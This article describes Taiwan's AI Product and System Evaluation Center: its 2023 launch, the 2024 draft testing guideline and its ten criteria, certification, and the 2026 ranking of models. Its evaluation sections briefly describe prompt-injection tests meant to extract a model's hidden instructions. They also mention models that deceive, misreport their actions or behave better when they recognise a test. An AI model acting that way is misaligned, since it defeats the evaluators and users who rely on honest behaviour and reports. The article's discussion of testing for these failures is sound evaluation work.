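# Taiwan's AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC)

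## Why Taiwan founded the centre and how it was organised, 2023 to 2024

The AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AI產品與系統評測中心, AIEC) is a testing body that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) launched in December 2023. The ministry meant it to test many kinds of AI products for safety, reliability and trustworthiness. It began with large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. By September 2026, its best-known product was a ranking of 188 LLMs by how well they understand Taiwan.

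moda itself was little more than a year old at the launch. It dates from August 2022, and its first minister was Audrey Tang, a programmer known for her work on online public consultation. Within moda, the Administration for Digital Industries (ADI) looks after software and other digital businesses, and it is the agency responsible for AIEC.

### What evaluation means here

In March 2024 the ADI (數位產業署) issued *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)*, a draft guideline on evaluating AI products and systems. It defines three terms that English translations tend to blur. Evaluation (評測) means testing an AI product or system and judging the result. Accreditation (認證) means that an accreditation body formally recognises a person or organisation, such as a laboratory, as competent to do a given job. Certification (驗證) means that a certifying body assesses a product using documents submitted by a recognised laboratory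 or the developer, so a chatbot can be evaluated without being certified.

To evaluate an LLM, a tester sends it a list of questions and compares its answers with what a good answer should contain. Testers usually reach a commercial model through an API, which lets their program send text to the model and get text back while the model stays on the company's computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can download and run the model.

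In April 2024, Tang gave an example of a test, recorded in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. AIEC's tool prompts the model to translate a request for some potato into Taiwanese Mandarin. The model passes if it writes 馬鈴薯 and fails if it writes 土豆, the usual word in mainland China.

### Industrial policy and a shortage of text

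One reason for the centre was economic. In February 2023 the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, approved the Taiwan AI Action Plan 2.0 for 2023 to 2026. It followed a four-year plan from 2018 with NT$40 billion in funding, and the new target was an AI industry worth more than NT$250 billion (about US$8.2 billion), according to AI Taiwan's *Executive Yuan announces artificial intelligence plan*. In 數位發展部's *晶片驅動臺灣產業創新* (2025), a later programme for AI in industry, moda lists the plan's five main lines as talent, technology and industry, the operating environment, international influence, and social questions. (One passage dates the approval to April 2024, but the ADI had quoted the plan a month earlier.) AIEC came under the operating environment, where the task, as quoted by the ADI, was to found the centre and promote AI rules and standards that connect with international ones.

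One of the centre's aims was to get compliant Taiwanese products into foreign markets faster, according to *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023), an account of the launch by Taipei Tech, the university that hosted it.

The other reason was that most of the Chinese text models are trained on is in Simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, while Taiwan uses Traditional Chinese. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, withdrew a Traditional Chinese model after it gave contested answers and its use of training data from China caused a dispute.

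That incident was the starting point of *調查報告* (Investigation Report), published in April 2025 by the Control Yuan (監察院), the branch of government that investigates other public bodies. Its three investigators mostly wanted to know why there was so little Traditional Chinese text to train on. They cite an estimate by the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the government's science agency, that Simplified Chinese makes up no more than 2% of the data in OpenAI's models and Traditional Chinese less than 0.1%. Li Yuh-jye, a researcher at Academia Sinica, told them that Taiwan's share was more like 1% of that 2%. Both figures are guesses from outside OpenAI, but both are far below the figure for Simplified Chinese.

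Taiwan's own Traditional Chinese model programme, TAIDE, which the NSTC began in April 2023, also had trouble finding text. It had only 58 datasets from public bodies, and the Control Yuan found that just two of them were complete on the government's open data platform. moda said it had offered TAIDE about 1,692 datasets after a meeting in August 2023, but TAIDE used none of them, and moda did not know this. Of 186 government websites, four carried the licence that lets developers copy text without asking permission.

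The investigators blamed moda and the cabinet for these problems, which puts AIEC in a slightly odd position. Testing can show that a model lacks Taiwanese vocabulary but cannot supply the missing text, and organising that supply was one of moda's own jobs.

The incident came two months before the launch, but it more likely made an existing plan look more urgent than prompted a new one. Lee Huai-jen of moda was already speaking in September 2023 of plans for the NSTC to evaluate and test TAIDE, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported, and the cabinet had approved the Action Plan months earlier. Taipei Tech's account of the launch does not mention Academia Sinica.

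In a report on a conference trip, officials from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) explained that the ministry had started with language models because their output was the most widely used. They were also concerned about cultural differences, writing that people in different places can read the same sentence differently, so large international companies should not decide alone how AI develops.

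### Launch and organisation

moda launched AIEC at Taipei Tech on 6 December 2023. Some accounts put the founding in 2024, which is wrong: 數位發展部 gave the exact day in its report to the legislature in May 2024. The slip is easy to make, since the draft guideline and the invitation to foreign developers both came in 2024.

Tang and the NSTC's head, Wu Cheng-chung, attended, along with officials from other agencies, industry associations and model developers including TAIDE, Meta and Microsoft. By Taipei Tech's account, Tang said that moda had to deal with the risks of AI as well as promote its use. The centre was meant to evaluate AI products fairly and reliably. By then, moda had drawn up ten criteria for LLMs and begun preliminary tests. It planned to set up certifying bodies and testing laboratories during 2024.

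The ADI defines AIEC as two groups, with the further duty of maintaining a website. A steering committee (制度推動委員會) makes the policy for the evaluation system and promotes it, and a technical review group (技術審議小組) helps make sure that the items to be tested are technically sound and complete. Although AIEC is called a centre, this definition includes neither a laboratory nor testers. Testing laboratories take applications from developers and run the tests.

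In April 2024, Tang described the same arrangement to foreign companies as a "two tiered system". In the upper tier, the steering committee guides AIEC in specifying what to evaluate, and a tool development laboratory builds software to evaluate it. In the lower tier, testing laboratories run the software on products and write reports. The government would pilot the first laboratory, and private ones would follow from 2025.

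Two research bodies do the technical work. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) is a large government-backed institute, legally a foundation. Three of its staff joined two ADI officials on a trip to Britain in March 2024 to discuss cooperation on AI evaluation, according to the officials' report, *赴英國參訪國家量測基準中心（NPL）討論AI評測合作議題* (林 and 鍾, 2024). The National Institute of Cyber Security (NICS) is a public body, and Tang assigned it the security side of the evaluations. According to moda's report to the legislature, NICS was also building a testing laboratory to ISO 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence, and training staff for it.

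The ADI's guideline mentions no founding law, legal personality, director or budget for AIEC, so it is less clear who pays and who decides. The centre looks like a ministry programme in which moda sets the policy, the ADI runs it, and ITRI and NICS carry it out. The ADI lists both institutes on the guideline's cover as "executing units" (執行單位), the usual label in Taiwan for organisations that do commissioned work for an agency. ITRI probably works under a contract or something similar, although the cover gives no terms or sums. The money presumably comes from moda, since it counts evaluation and certification among its four AI tasks, alongside talent, technology and industry. Tang called moda the centre's "competent authority", the legal term in Taiwan for the agency in charge of something.

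### The invitation to foreign developers

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) met with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 17 April 2024, according to the ministry. Much of the meeting concerned an online deliberation in which some 450 people had discussed AI and false information, but Tang also invited the four companies to join a pilot.

AIEC offered to test companies' new models if they gave it API access shortly before or at release. It would tell each company whether the new version did better or worse than the last. It would share a sample of the test questions and withhold the rest, presumably so that nobody could train a model on the answers. TAIDE was already in the pilot.

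Tang told the companies that for open-weight models, "we don't actually need your permission, we can just do this ourselves". She still preferred an agreement, because it would let AIEC test models while their developers were preparing them for release. AIEC could in principle have tested the commercial models too, as an ordinary paying customer, so it needed the companies' cooperation only for access before release.

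The answers in moda's transcript were less enthusiastic than later summaries suggest. Max Chen of Meta said that anyone was free to evaluate the company's open Llama models and that he would be interested in the results. For Meta AI, the company's chatbot, he promised only to take AIEC's standards to the product teams. He also objected that a foundation model built for the whole world is not a finished product for Taiwan, so it is fairer to expect Taiwanese usage from versions tuned for Taiwan. Tang accepted this objection.

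Google's Anita Chen was the most reluctant. She said that submitting a model for evaluation might conflict with privacy, security and the protection of trade secrets, and that Google would rather publish documentation on a model's intended uses and known risks. Tang replied that she wanted API access, not the model itself. Chen answered that the question Google had received beforehand used the word "submit", and agreed to consult her team. Emma Liao of Microsoft said that her company only licensed its LLM and probably could not comment. Teddy Lee of OpenAI mentioned a programme that already gave outside researchers access. He imagined a similar arrangement for AIEC, perhaps with more access, after he had talked to the team that ran the programme.

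Tang described this as "two commitments", from OpenAI and Meta. moda more cautiously announced "preliminary agreement" by those two and a positive attitude from all four, a generous description of Google's and Microsoft's responses. In May, Timmy Lin, the moda section chief for AI applications, still said that Meta and OpenAI had "tentatively agreed", according to SayIt's *2024-05-09 Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024). So the only developer clearly taking part in spring 2024 was TAIDE, a Taiwanese government programme.

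### How much the centre could test

Soon after AIEC was founded, Tang said she thought it tested "the most broad range" of potential AI risks among its counterparts worldwide. She described privacy, security, reliability, transparency and explainability as standard criteria, to which AIEC added fairness, resilience, safety, accuracy and accountability.

This is a defensible description of the list, but most of the list was borrowed. Tang told the companies in April that it combined items from American, European and international frameworks. Only the accuracy criterion, with its Taiwanese vocabulary, was missing from the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute.

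AIEC's early testing fell short of this claim. The first version of the tool handled only LLMs, and the ADI's March 2024 guideline set out tests for five of the ten criteria: accuracy, reliability, security, privacy and fairness. These included only two of the five criteria that Tang presented as AIEC's additions. In April she acknowledged that some criteria needed expert review or public input rather than an automatic test. Testing of object detection, audio, video and multimodal models was planned for 2025 and after. In May moda still described its LLM tests to the legislature as preliminary.

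A narrower claim has somewhat better support. After visiting Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute and the British Standards Institution, 林 and 鍾 concluded that Taiwan had moved faster than its hosts in the practical testing of LLMs. But they were comparing Taiwan with a measurement laboratory, a research institute and a standards body. Their itinerary did not include the AI Safety Institute, which the British government had set up to test advanced models and which Tang had named in April as the British counterpart.

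## The 2024 draft guideline and its tests

The draft guideline that the ADI (數位產業署) issued in March 2024 is the fullest account of what AIEC meant to test and how. The test procedures take up six of its 29 pages, and about ten others give management advice, such as estimating a risk as roughly its impact times its likelihood, protecting whistleblowers, and switching off systems that the organisation cannot control.

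The guideline is voluntary. The ADI wrote it for five industries moda oversees: information, telecommunications, broadcasting, cybersecurity and the internet. Banks and carmakers are therefore outside its scope, even though the document opens with examples of hackers getting past a bank's face recognition and a self-driving car failing to recognise an object.

The reference list has only four entries. The two foreign ones are NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and the European Union's AI Act, which the ADI used in draft form. The other two are Taiwanese schemes for checking the security of phone apps and of internet-connected devices. These schemes probably influenced AIEC's plan for laboratories and certificates.

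It is unclear whether a final version followed. In May, 呂 and 林 (2024) wrote in *微軟西雅圖「Power Asia研討會」參訪交流報告* that moda would publish both the general norms and the tests in the first half of that year. 呂 headed the ADI and 林 was one of its section chiefs, so they were in a position to know, but they still called the guideline a draft. An online guide to the centre, *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南* (2026), lists the same ten criteria and four risk levels, which might suggest that little had changed. The guide is weak evidence, however, because it also dates results for GPT-5 to 2024 and calls evaluation mandatory for high-risk products, which the ADI's draft does not.

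### Four risk levels

The ADI took its four risk levels from the draft EU act. A product's level depends on what people use it for, not on how capable its model is.

A system that scores citizens by their behaviour is an unacceptable risk. The ADI writes that using such products is forbidden, but the guideline is voluntary, so this describes the European rule more than it gives an instruction.

Systems that screen CVs, score people's credit, mark exams or process visas are high-risk. Developers may have such products evaluated against the ten criteria, depending on the field. For LLMs, the ADI recommends that developers run its tests.

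The draft classes chatbots, deepfake generators and systems that recognise emotions as limited-risk. Their developers decide whether to test, but they should tell people beforehand what harm could come from interacting with the system. (The ADI's list misprints the word for "deepfake", with the words for "video games" inserted in the middle.) Spam filters and everything the ADI does not list elsewhere are low-risk, and the ADI leaves these to the companies.

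New Taipei City adopted nearly the same levels in August 2025, in *新北市政府使用人工智慧作業指引*, a trial guideline for its agencies and schools. The guideline classifies a chatbot that answers residents' questions as limited risk and a model that helps draft regulations as high risk, although both could run on the same LLM. The city is stricter than the ADI because it requires its agencies to send high-risk applications to its own security laboratory or to AIEC for testing before using them. The guideline's reference list includes NIST, ISO and several Taiwanese government manuals, but not the ADI's draft.

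moda itself has since moved away from the four levels. In July 2026 it published *人工智慧風險分類框架* (AI Risk Classification Framework), for ministries that write AI rules for the industries they supervise. Officials go through 20 kinds of risk and ask whether each could cause serious harm in a given use, leaving existing safeguards out of account. A single yes makes that use high-risk. A ministry could well put a chatbot in this class, since one of moda's examples of serious harm is false disaster or public health advice that costs lives. But the framework is not a new edition of the ADI's guideline. moda wrote it for regulators, and it contains no test procedures and no mention of AIEC.

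### The ten criteria

According to Tang, the list of criteria draws on parts of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as well as the American, European and international frameworks. The ADI defines all ten criteria, including the five it has no tests for.

| Criterion | What the ADI means by it | Tests in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (安全性) | A failure does not harm people, property or the environment | None |
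| Explainability (可解釋性) | People can find or describe how inputs lead to outputs | None |
| Resilience (彈性) | The system adapts to different environments, needs and conditions | None |
| Fairness (公平性) | The system treats groups and individuals equally, without bias | Swapping personal attributes |
| Accuracy (準確性) | Outputs come close to the true result | Taiwanese vocabulary |
| Transparency (透明性) | Users know enough about the system's purpose, data and design to avoid unfounded assumptions | None |
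| Accountability (當責性) | Developers answer for what the system does and can trace its decisions | None |
| Reliability (可靠性) | The system still performs well when inputs are noisy or unusual | Keywords and misspelt words |
| Privacy (隱私) | Developers grade and control the harm from exposing facts about a person | Identity, phone and card numbers |
| Security (資安) | The system withstands attack, unauthorised access and misuse | Prompt injection |

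The English label "resilient" is a little misleading. The Chinese word means flexibility, and the ADI defines it as adjusting and expanding to meet new demands, without including recovery from a failure.

Most of the criteria without tests are hard to assess by asking a model questions. For example, accountability depends on how a company organises itself, and the ADI notes that assessing safety usually requires trials on site, in a factory or on a road.

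### How the tool runs a test

The tester chooses the tests, the product's risk level and its field of use on screen. The tool then runs the tests through the product's API and displays the results. The ADI gives the example of a short program that asks an OpenAI model to translate an English sentence into Traditional Chinese.

Developers also have to declare the settings their product runs on. The best known is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. The top_p setting rules out the least likely words, max_tokens caps the length of the answer, and two penalties discourage repetition. The ADI wants the declared settings to match the product under evaluation. Otherwise a company could submit a low-temperature version for testing and sell one that runs at a higher temperature.

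A chatbot's answers also depend on more than these settings. Companies usually give a chatbot hidden instructions, and some connect it to a search engine. Either can change its answers more than the temperature does. The test covers these additions only if the API leads to the finished chatbot. Otherwise the laboratory is testing a bare model that customers never use. Meta's Max Chen raised a similar objection in April 2024.

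When a request fails, the sample program should return an empty answer. An empty answer would fail a vocabulary test but pass a test for leaked card numbers, so the tool would have to exclude failed requests from the score.

### The five sets of tests

To test accuracy, the tester builds a collection of words particular to Taiwan, sorted into concrete nouns, abstract nouns, verbs, adjectives and specialist terms. The tool then checks whether the model's output uses them, as in Tang's example of the potato. This test is much narrower than the ADI's own definition of accuracy, because a model that used Taiwanese vocabulary could pass even if it got every date in Taiwanese history wrong.

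The reliability tests are more varied. In one, the tester picks several Taiwanese words, makes a short article from them and asks the model for the article's keywords, which should match the original words. In another, the model writes an article from a single word, and the tool checks whether the model picks out that word when it summarises the text. This second test shows whether the model's writing and summarising agree, but not whether either is right, so a model that misunderstands a word the same way both times will pass.

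The remaining reliability test uses misspelt words. The tester puts a Taiwanese word into a short sentence, then replaces one of the word's characters with a wrong one or reverses the order of its characters. The model has to translate the sentence, and it passes if the translation conveys the intended word. This is the only one of the three reliability tests that adds the kind of noise described in the ADI's definition of reliability.

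The tool's security test covers only prompt injection, an attack in which someone gives a model text that it treats as a new instruction, overriding what its developer told it to do. The tool sends some text meant to make the model reveal its hidden instructions and other text meant to make it break its rules, then checks the replies for signs that the attack worked. The ADI does not mention testing for attack text hidden in a web page or document that the model reads while doing a task for a user, or for unauthorised access, which is part of the ADI's own definition of security.

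The privacy test checks the model's answers for national identity, landline, mobile and credit card numbers. The tester sends a set of short prompts, and the tool, with human help if necessary, looks for anything in the right format. This is easy to automate, because a Taiwanese identity number is always a letter followed by nine digits. But the test checks only the format, so a model would fail for making up an identity number to illustrate a form. The test would also miss other private information, such as a real person's illness.

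To test fairness, the tester writes questions that mention a personal attribute, swaps the attribute and checks whether the answer stays the same. The ADI lists 16 attributes: race, skin colour, age, gender, sexual orientation, gender identity, nationality, place of residence, religion, politics, occupation, marriage, pregnancy, breastfeeding, disability and caring for family. 林 and 鍾 recorded that AIEC was also using Taiwanese words and cultural references to test fairness, but the ADI's procedure has no such step.

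### A worked fairness test

Suppose a company has an LLM that screens CVs (the numbers here are invented). The tester writes 100 CVs, each in two versions that differ only in that one mentions the applicant is pregnant. The model answers "invite" or "reject" for each of the 200 versions. Its consistency score is the share of the 100 pairs in which both versions get the same answer.

Model A invites both applicants in 60 pairs, rejects both in 30 and gives different answers in the other 10, which gives it a score of 90%. In all 10 of those pairs it rejects the pregnant applicant, so it invites 70 applicants who do not mention a pregnancy and only 60 who do.

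Model B also invites both applicants in 60 pairs and rejects both in 30, so it scores 90%. But five of its 10 mixed pairs go against the pregnant applicant and five in her favour, so it invites 65 applicants from each group.

Both models have the same score, but only Model A seems to be discriminating. If the mixed pairs were random, like coin tosses, the probability that all 10 would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Model B may just be inconsistent. The tester could check by sending it each CV twice, unchanged. If the answer still changes in about 10 cases, the likely cause is the temperature setting rather than the pregnancy.

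A model can also score high and still be unfair. A model that rejects everyone scores 100%. A model that marks applicants down for taking two years off to look after a child also scores 100%, because both versions of the CV contain the break. Sometimes the answers should differ. A good model may well answer a question about whether a medicine is safe differently if the user adds that she is pregnant. The test therefore makes sense only for questions where the attribute should not matter, and someone has to choose those questions.

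Chatbots write paragraphs, which are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers because two paragraphs are rarely identical. A person or a program must decide whether a warmer tone or an extra warning counts as a different answer. The ADI gives no rule for this, and it doesn't set a number of questions or a pass mark for fairness or any other criterion.

呂 and 林, both in the agency's leadership, wrote that accuracy and fairness are not easy to judge, that fairness depends on which aspect is considered, and that checking answers by hand is hard. They added that the centre needed to think more about how to convince the public.

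### The case for automatic tests, and what they miss

There is still a good case for starting with what a program can check. Developers release new versions every few months, and automatic tests are easy to repeat. moda also planned for several private laboratories to run the same software, which works only if they get roughly the same result for the same model, and panels of experts would find that difficult. Britain's AI Safety Institute was already testing advanced models for more general dangers, but no foreign institute was likely to build a test of Taiwanese vocabulary.

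Starting with text was sensible for similar reasons. 林 and 鍾 concluded that different applications need different methods, and a test with misspelt words cannot evaluate a camera that detects objects. Lin said the centre was working on separate evaluations for images and sound.

The weaker part of the design is its choice of which products to test. The ADI recommends the tests only for high-risk LLM products, but many of the high-risk systems on its list, such as remote face recognition, are not usually LLMs. Chatbots, the most common LLM product, count as limited risk, so their makers may skip the tests. It is also hard to assign a risk level to a general-purpose model before anyone has turned it into a product, and Tang was inviting Meta and OpenAI to submit such models. Testers choose the risk level on the tool's opening screen, and the ADI names nobody to check their choice.

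The draft also has no test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The closest test uses attack text to try to make a model break its rules, but it measures whether the model's restrictions hold, not what the model could do without them. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, because people who download them can train away many of their restrictions.

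The tests also don't cover deceptive behaviour, such as a model giving a false account of what it has done or behaving better when it recognises a test. The ADI's tool would detect neither, because it compares answers with a list of expected words, formats or attack results.

moda did take up these dangers later. In its 2026 framework it lists deception, manipulation and acquiring resources autonomously among the dangerous capabilities that an AI system may have, and one of its examples of serious harm is a system that helps someone get information about obtaining controlled dangerous substances. Ministries now have to consider whether the AI in their industries poses such risks, but moda does not tell them how to test for it.

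## Trial tests, certificates and legal standing, 2024 to early 2026

*台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南*, the online guide of March 2026, describes four steps for a developer who wants AIEC to test a model. The guide misdates GPT-5's results, so its details need some caution, but the outline fits what Tang and the ADI described two years earlier.

The developer first applies to AIEC with a product description, a technical manual and the model's API documentation. This step also includes a preliminary risk classification. The developer then connects the model to the test tool. For a cloud model, this means giving the tool API access, as in the ADI's draft. Banks and defence companies that can't let data leave their premises can have the model tested offline, an option the draft did not include.

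The third step is a free practice test with about 1,725 public questions, so the developer can see where the model does badly and fix it before the formal test. The formal test uses confidential questions. The laboratory reports the raw results, and NICS checks the report against the law and the relevant standards before issuing a certificate.

A model that scores higher on the public questions than on the confidential ones may have memorised the test. Suppose it gets 90% of the public questions right but only 70% of the confidential ones. If the two sets are equally hard, the model probably saw the public questions in training, whether or not its developer intended it to, and the 70% is the better guide to how it will do with real users.

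However, testing a cloud model through its API sends the confidential questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could in principle keep a copy and train the next version on them. Testing offline or replacing the questions after each round avoids this problem. The guide mentions "contamination-free" test data but does not explain how AIEC keeps it that way.

### Who tests and who certifies

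According to the guide, ITRI's measurement centre is the first approved laboratory and NICS is the certifying body, and AIEC separates testing from certification to prevent conflicts of interest. ITRI's role is plausible, since a manager from its measurement centre went on the 2024 trip to Britain. NICS's role is less clear. In May 2024 moda told the legislature that NICS was building its own testing laboratory. If NICS certified products it had also tested, the separation would do little to prevent conflicts of interest. Both institutes also worked on the draft guideline, so neither can assess the tests themselves with much independence.

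Tang had expected private laboratories to join from 2025, and Timmy Lin had said that AIEC would help companies set them up. The guide names only ITRI's laboratory.

According to the guide, AIEC also planned to get accreditation from the Taiwan Accreditation Foundation within two years so that other countries would recognise its reports. Foreign recognition matters for one of the centre's original aims, getting Taiwanese products into foreign markets faster. Until AIEC is accredited, a foreign buyer has little reason to accept its reports in place of the buyer's own tests.

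### How much AIEC had tested by the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, AIEC had tested 90 products and models that companies sent in, according to moda's April 2026 report to the legislature. It had also tested 77 open-weight language models from large international companies on its own initiative.

In its October 2025 report, moda named some of the companies it had worked with on model tests: the chip designer MediaTek, the cloud company Taiwan AI Cloud, the research institute of the electronics maker Hon Hai, and Chang Chun Petrochemical. Chang Chun's inclusion suggests that AIEC's customers included companies that use AI in their own business as well as those that sell it. moda gave each company feedback on the various indicators, which may have been more useful to them than a certificate.

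AIEC tested the open-weight models with questions from school exams. In October 2025 moda still described questions from the exam that pupils take at the end of junior high school. By April 2026 it described questions from the GSAT, the university entrance exam, and questions on Taiwan values. moda did not explain the change. One likely reason is that the best models were getting nearly full marks on the easier exam, which made it hard to distinguish between them.

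The first published results are harder to establish. The guide describes a round of 42 models in 2024, but its list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The 42 can't simply be an early batch of moda's 77 open-weight models either, because GPT-5 is not open-weight. The guide's scores aren't much use without a reliable date or a description of the test. moda's two reports give the number of models and the kind of questions, but no scores.

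moda does not give the number of certificates either. This is a little odd, because it does count successes in its other testing schemes. In the October report, 12 companies had passed a check of the security of chip-making equipment, and in the April report 37 products had passed one for "zero trust" network security, which makes users and devices prove who they are each time they connect. For AIEC, moda counts only completed tests. The 90 could include failures, or several versions of one product, and it would be a mistake to read it as 90 certified products.

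moda's target for 2026 is also a number of tests. It wants AIEC to have tested 145 open-weight models in total by the end of the year, 68 more than at the end of 2025. moda says this will help companies choose a model with less trial and error. It set no target for certificates or for testing products submitted by companies. By this point the centre seems to have been putting more effort into comparing models that anyone can download than into certifying products, as originally planned.

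### Budgets

The April 2026 report does not list a budget for AIEC, although it includes many other sums, such as NT$10 billion set aside for investment in AI start-ups and other digital companies.

moda's March 2025 plan for AI in industry contains a figure that is easy to mistake for an AIEC target. moda wants 100 companies to take part in "verification testing" and another 300 to start using the results. But the things under test there are ready-made AI tools, which the companies try out in their own work, and moda hopes that the tools will halve the time they spend on producing content. The 100 companies are trial users, and moda does not connect them with AIEC.

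### The case of ACE-1-24B

On 15 October 2025 APMIC, which sells AI systems to businesses, announced that its model ACE-1-24B had passed AIEC's trustworthiness test. APMIC called it one of the first Traditional Chinese models in Taiwan to pass, according to mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification*.

APMIC aims the model at banks, government agencies and manufacturers, for work such as answering questions about regulations and analysing financial documents. Customers can run it on their own computers, so their data does not have to leave the country. The company trained it especially in mathematical logic, everyday reasoning and the use of software tools.

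APMIC's announcement gave almost no detail about the test, omitting the scores, the pass mark and the number of questions. This makes the result hard to use. A buyer can't tell, for example, whether AIEC would pass a model that reveals a card number in one answer out of a hundred. The ADI set no pass marks in the 2024 draft either.

APMIC also listed explainability, along with security and fairness, as part of AIEC's framework. The draft defines explainability but has no test for it. AIEC may have added one by October 2025, but APMIC was more likely describing the list of ten criteria than the tests its model took. The guide, written five months later, still lists the five criteria that the draft had tests for as the most important. APMIC did say that ACE-1-24B writes out its reasoning step by step, which makes it easier to follow. That is a feature of the model, not a test result, and the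 written steps may not match how the model reached its answer.

It is unclear whether APMIC received a certificate. APMIC's founder, Wu Bohan, and the announcement's headline both refer to the model's "certification", but the rest of the announcement describes passing a test. The ADI distinguishes between the two, and the announcement does not mention NICS or any other certifying body.

A certificate does not cover every risk a bank may face in using ACE-1-24B. The model can connect to databases and other outside software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such links. It may then read documents in which someone has hidden instructions, an attack that the draft's security test does not cover. If the bank trains the model further on its own files, the result is also a different model from the one AIEC tested.

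Nor does a pass mean that the model gives sound financial or legal answers. By the guide's account, the accuracy test had grown beyond Taiwanese vocabulary to cover facts, law and logic, using high-school exam questions. That is a real improvement on the draft, but a school question about the constitution is a long way from a question about how much capital a bank must hold. (APMIC's later claim to a place in the global top five, which Wang reported in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5*, rests on AIEC's ranking of May 2026 and not on this test.)

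### AIEC and the AI Basic Act

Taiwan had no general AI law when APMIC made its announcement. The NSTC was in charge of drafting one in early 2024, as 林 and 鍾 recorded. The cabinet handed the bill to moda on 26 February 2025 and approved the text on 28 August, according to moda's October 2025 report. The legislature passed the AI Basic Act (人工智慧基本法) on 23 December 2025, a little over two years after AIEC's launch.

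Legislators attached a resolution to the Act. It gave moda, the NSTC, the education and health ministries and other agencies three months to assess how AI affects children, human rights and gender equality, and to publish the results. A cabinet minister responsible for science and technology was to supervise the work. The resolution also asked moda to plan a permanent system for repeating the assessments. In its April 2026 report, moda wrote that it had completed the first assessments after consulting experts and the responsible ministries.

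moda also used the Act as the basis for revising its draft risk classification framework. In April 2026 it was still consulting experts and companies, and it planned to send the draft to the cabinet and publish it once approved. It would go on helping ministries write their rules, and revise the framework in the light of that work.

AIEC's role is advisory. According to moda, the centre can offer ministries advice, technical support and testing when they set up their own evaluation schemes. moda also plans to work with ministries on tools for subjects such as children, gender equality, human rights and local culture. It does not describe AIEC as a regulator, or say that the Act names the centre or requires anyone to take its tests. The ADI's guideline is also voluntary. So in April 2026 a company could apparently sell an untested chatbot in Taiwan, or one that had failed AIEC's tests, without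 breaking any rule that moda mentions.

The ministries could change this. The Financial Supervisory Commission, which oversees banks, might require them to have some of their systems tested, and AIEC would be an obvious choice to do the testing. moda was preparing for something like this before the Act passed. On 15 April 2025 it held a meeting on AI evaluation for 28 ministries and agencies, including the commission and the ministries of health, transport and economic affairs, and shared its experience of testing. New Taipei City's rule for its own agencies is an early case of compulsory testing.

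Medicine may be the next field. According to the guide, AIEC and Taiwan's Food and Drug Administration jointly manage the evaluation of medical AI, and guidelines from 2025 require tests on data from Taiwan's population and "full algorithm explainability". No large neural network could meet the second requirement if it were taken literally. moda's April report does not mention the arrangement, so relying on this account would be unwise.

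### The trip to Britain

The officials who visited Britain in March 2024 were looking for partners as well as ideas. Their three main hosts, the National Physical Laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute and the British Standards Institution, jointly run the AI Standards Hub, which helps companies and civil society groups take part in writing international standards. 林 and 鍾 admired how the three divided the work. As they saw it, the Turing Institute does the research, the laboratory works on standards and measurement, and the standards institution gets companies to use the results. In Taiwan, moda was doing much of this itself, and they recommended bringing in university researchers and the economic ministry's standards bureau.

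Andrew Thompson of the National Physical Laboratory told them to judge training data by its accuracy, its coverage, how well it transfers to new situations and what users need. One of his examples of bad data was a picture of a ship labelled as a buoy. Staff at the British Standards Institution also stressed testing the data as well as the finished model. This advice is sensible, but AIEC could follow it only with a developer's help, because the ADI's automatic tests cover a model's answers and few companies let outsiders inspect their training data.

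林 and 鍾 also recommended separate tests for uses such as face recognition, and checks throughout a product's life, including development. For the development stage, they suggested drawing on ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A single round of questions can't show whether a company keeps testing a product after it changes.

The visitors came home without a signed agreement. The Turing Institute invited them to an online workshop in April, which ITRI's staff promised to attend, and the British Standards Institution offered to keep in touch by email and video call. The officials wanted to start by exchanging datasets and testing tools, and later to have both countries test models under the same framework. They reported that their hosts were very interested in Taiwan's data.

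### Partners in France and America

By 2026 the partners moda named were French and American. According to moda's April 2026 report, AIEC and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory, had studied how well AI understands dialects and proverbs and planned to publish the results together. The project is small but is the most concrete of AIEC's foreign links. It also suits the centre, because proverbs are a good test of a model's cultural knowledge beyond vocabulary.

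In April 2026, moda was still planning to try out UL 3115, a certification scheme for AI, with UL Solutions, an American company that tests and certifies products. AIEC would help test the procedure in Taiwan first. If the scheme becomes widely used abroad, it could help Taiwanese exporters more than AIEC's own certificate.

moda also writes of linking up with NIST, whose risk framework had shaped the ten criteria. NIST houses the American counterpart of Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), but moda mentions no joint testing with it and no agreement with any foreign safety institute.

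Unlike the British institute, AIEC does not seem to test frontier models, the most advanced ones, before their release. Tang offered to do so in April 2024, but moda's later reports record no such test. They describe tests of products that companies sent in and of open-weight models, which are already public when AIEC downloads them. Some companies may well have sent in products before launching them, but none of those moda names was building frontier models. The British institute looks for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, which a developer has good reason to find before release. AIEC can test whether a model uses Taiwanese words, but a developer such as OpenAI could fix that just as easily after release.

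## The 2026 ranking of models on their understanding of Taiwan

In 2026 AIEC became known for a ranking of LLMs by how well they understand Taiwan. moda presents the ranking as part of its policy on sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country builds or runs to follow its own laws and reflect its own language and outlook.

### The case for sovereign AI

When moda announced AIEC's latest results on 2 September 2026, its minister, Lin Yi-ching, gave two reasons why most countries want their own AI (邱, 2026, *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系*). A model usually reflects the views and ideology of the country that trained it, and the servers it runs on are subject to the law of the country where they are located. He added that a model may answer in Traditional Chinese and still apply another country's political narratives, legal system or social context.

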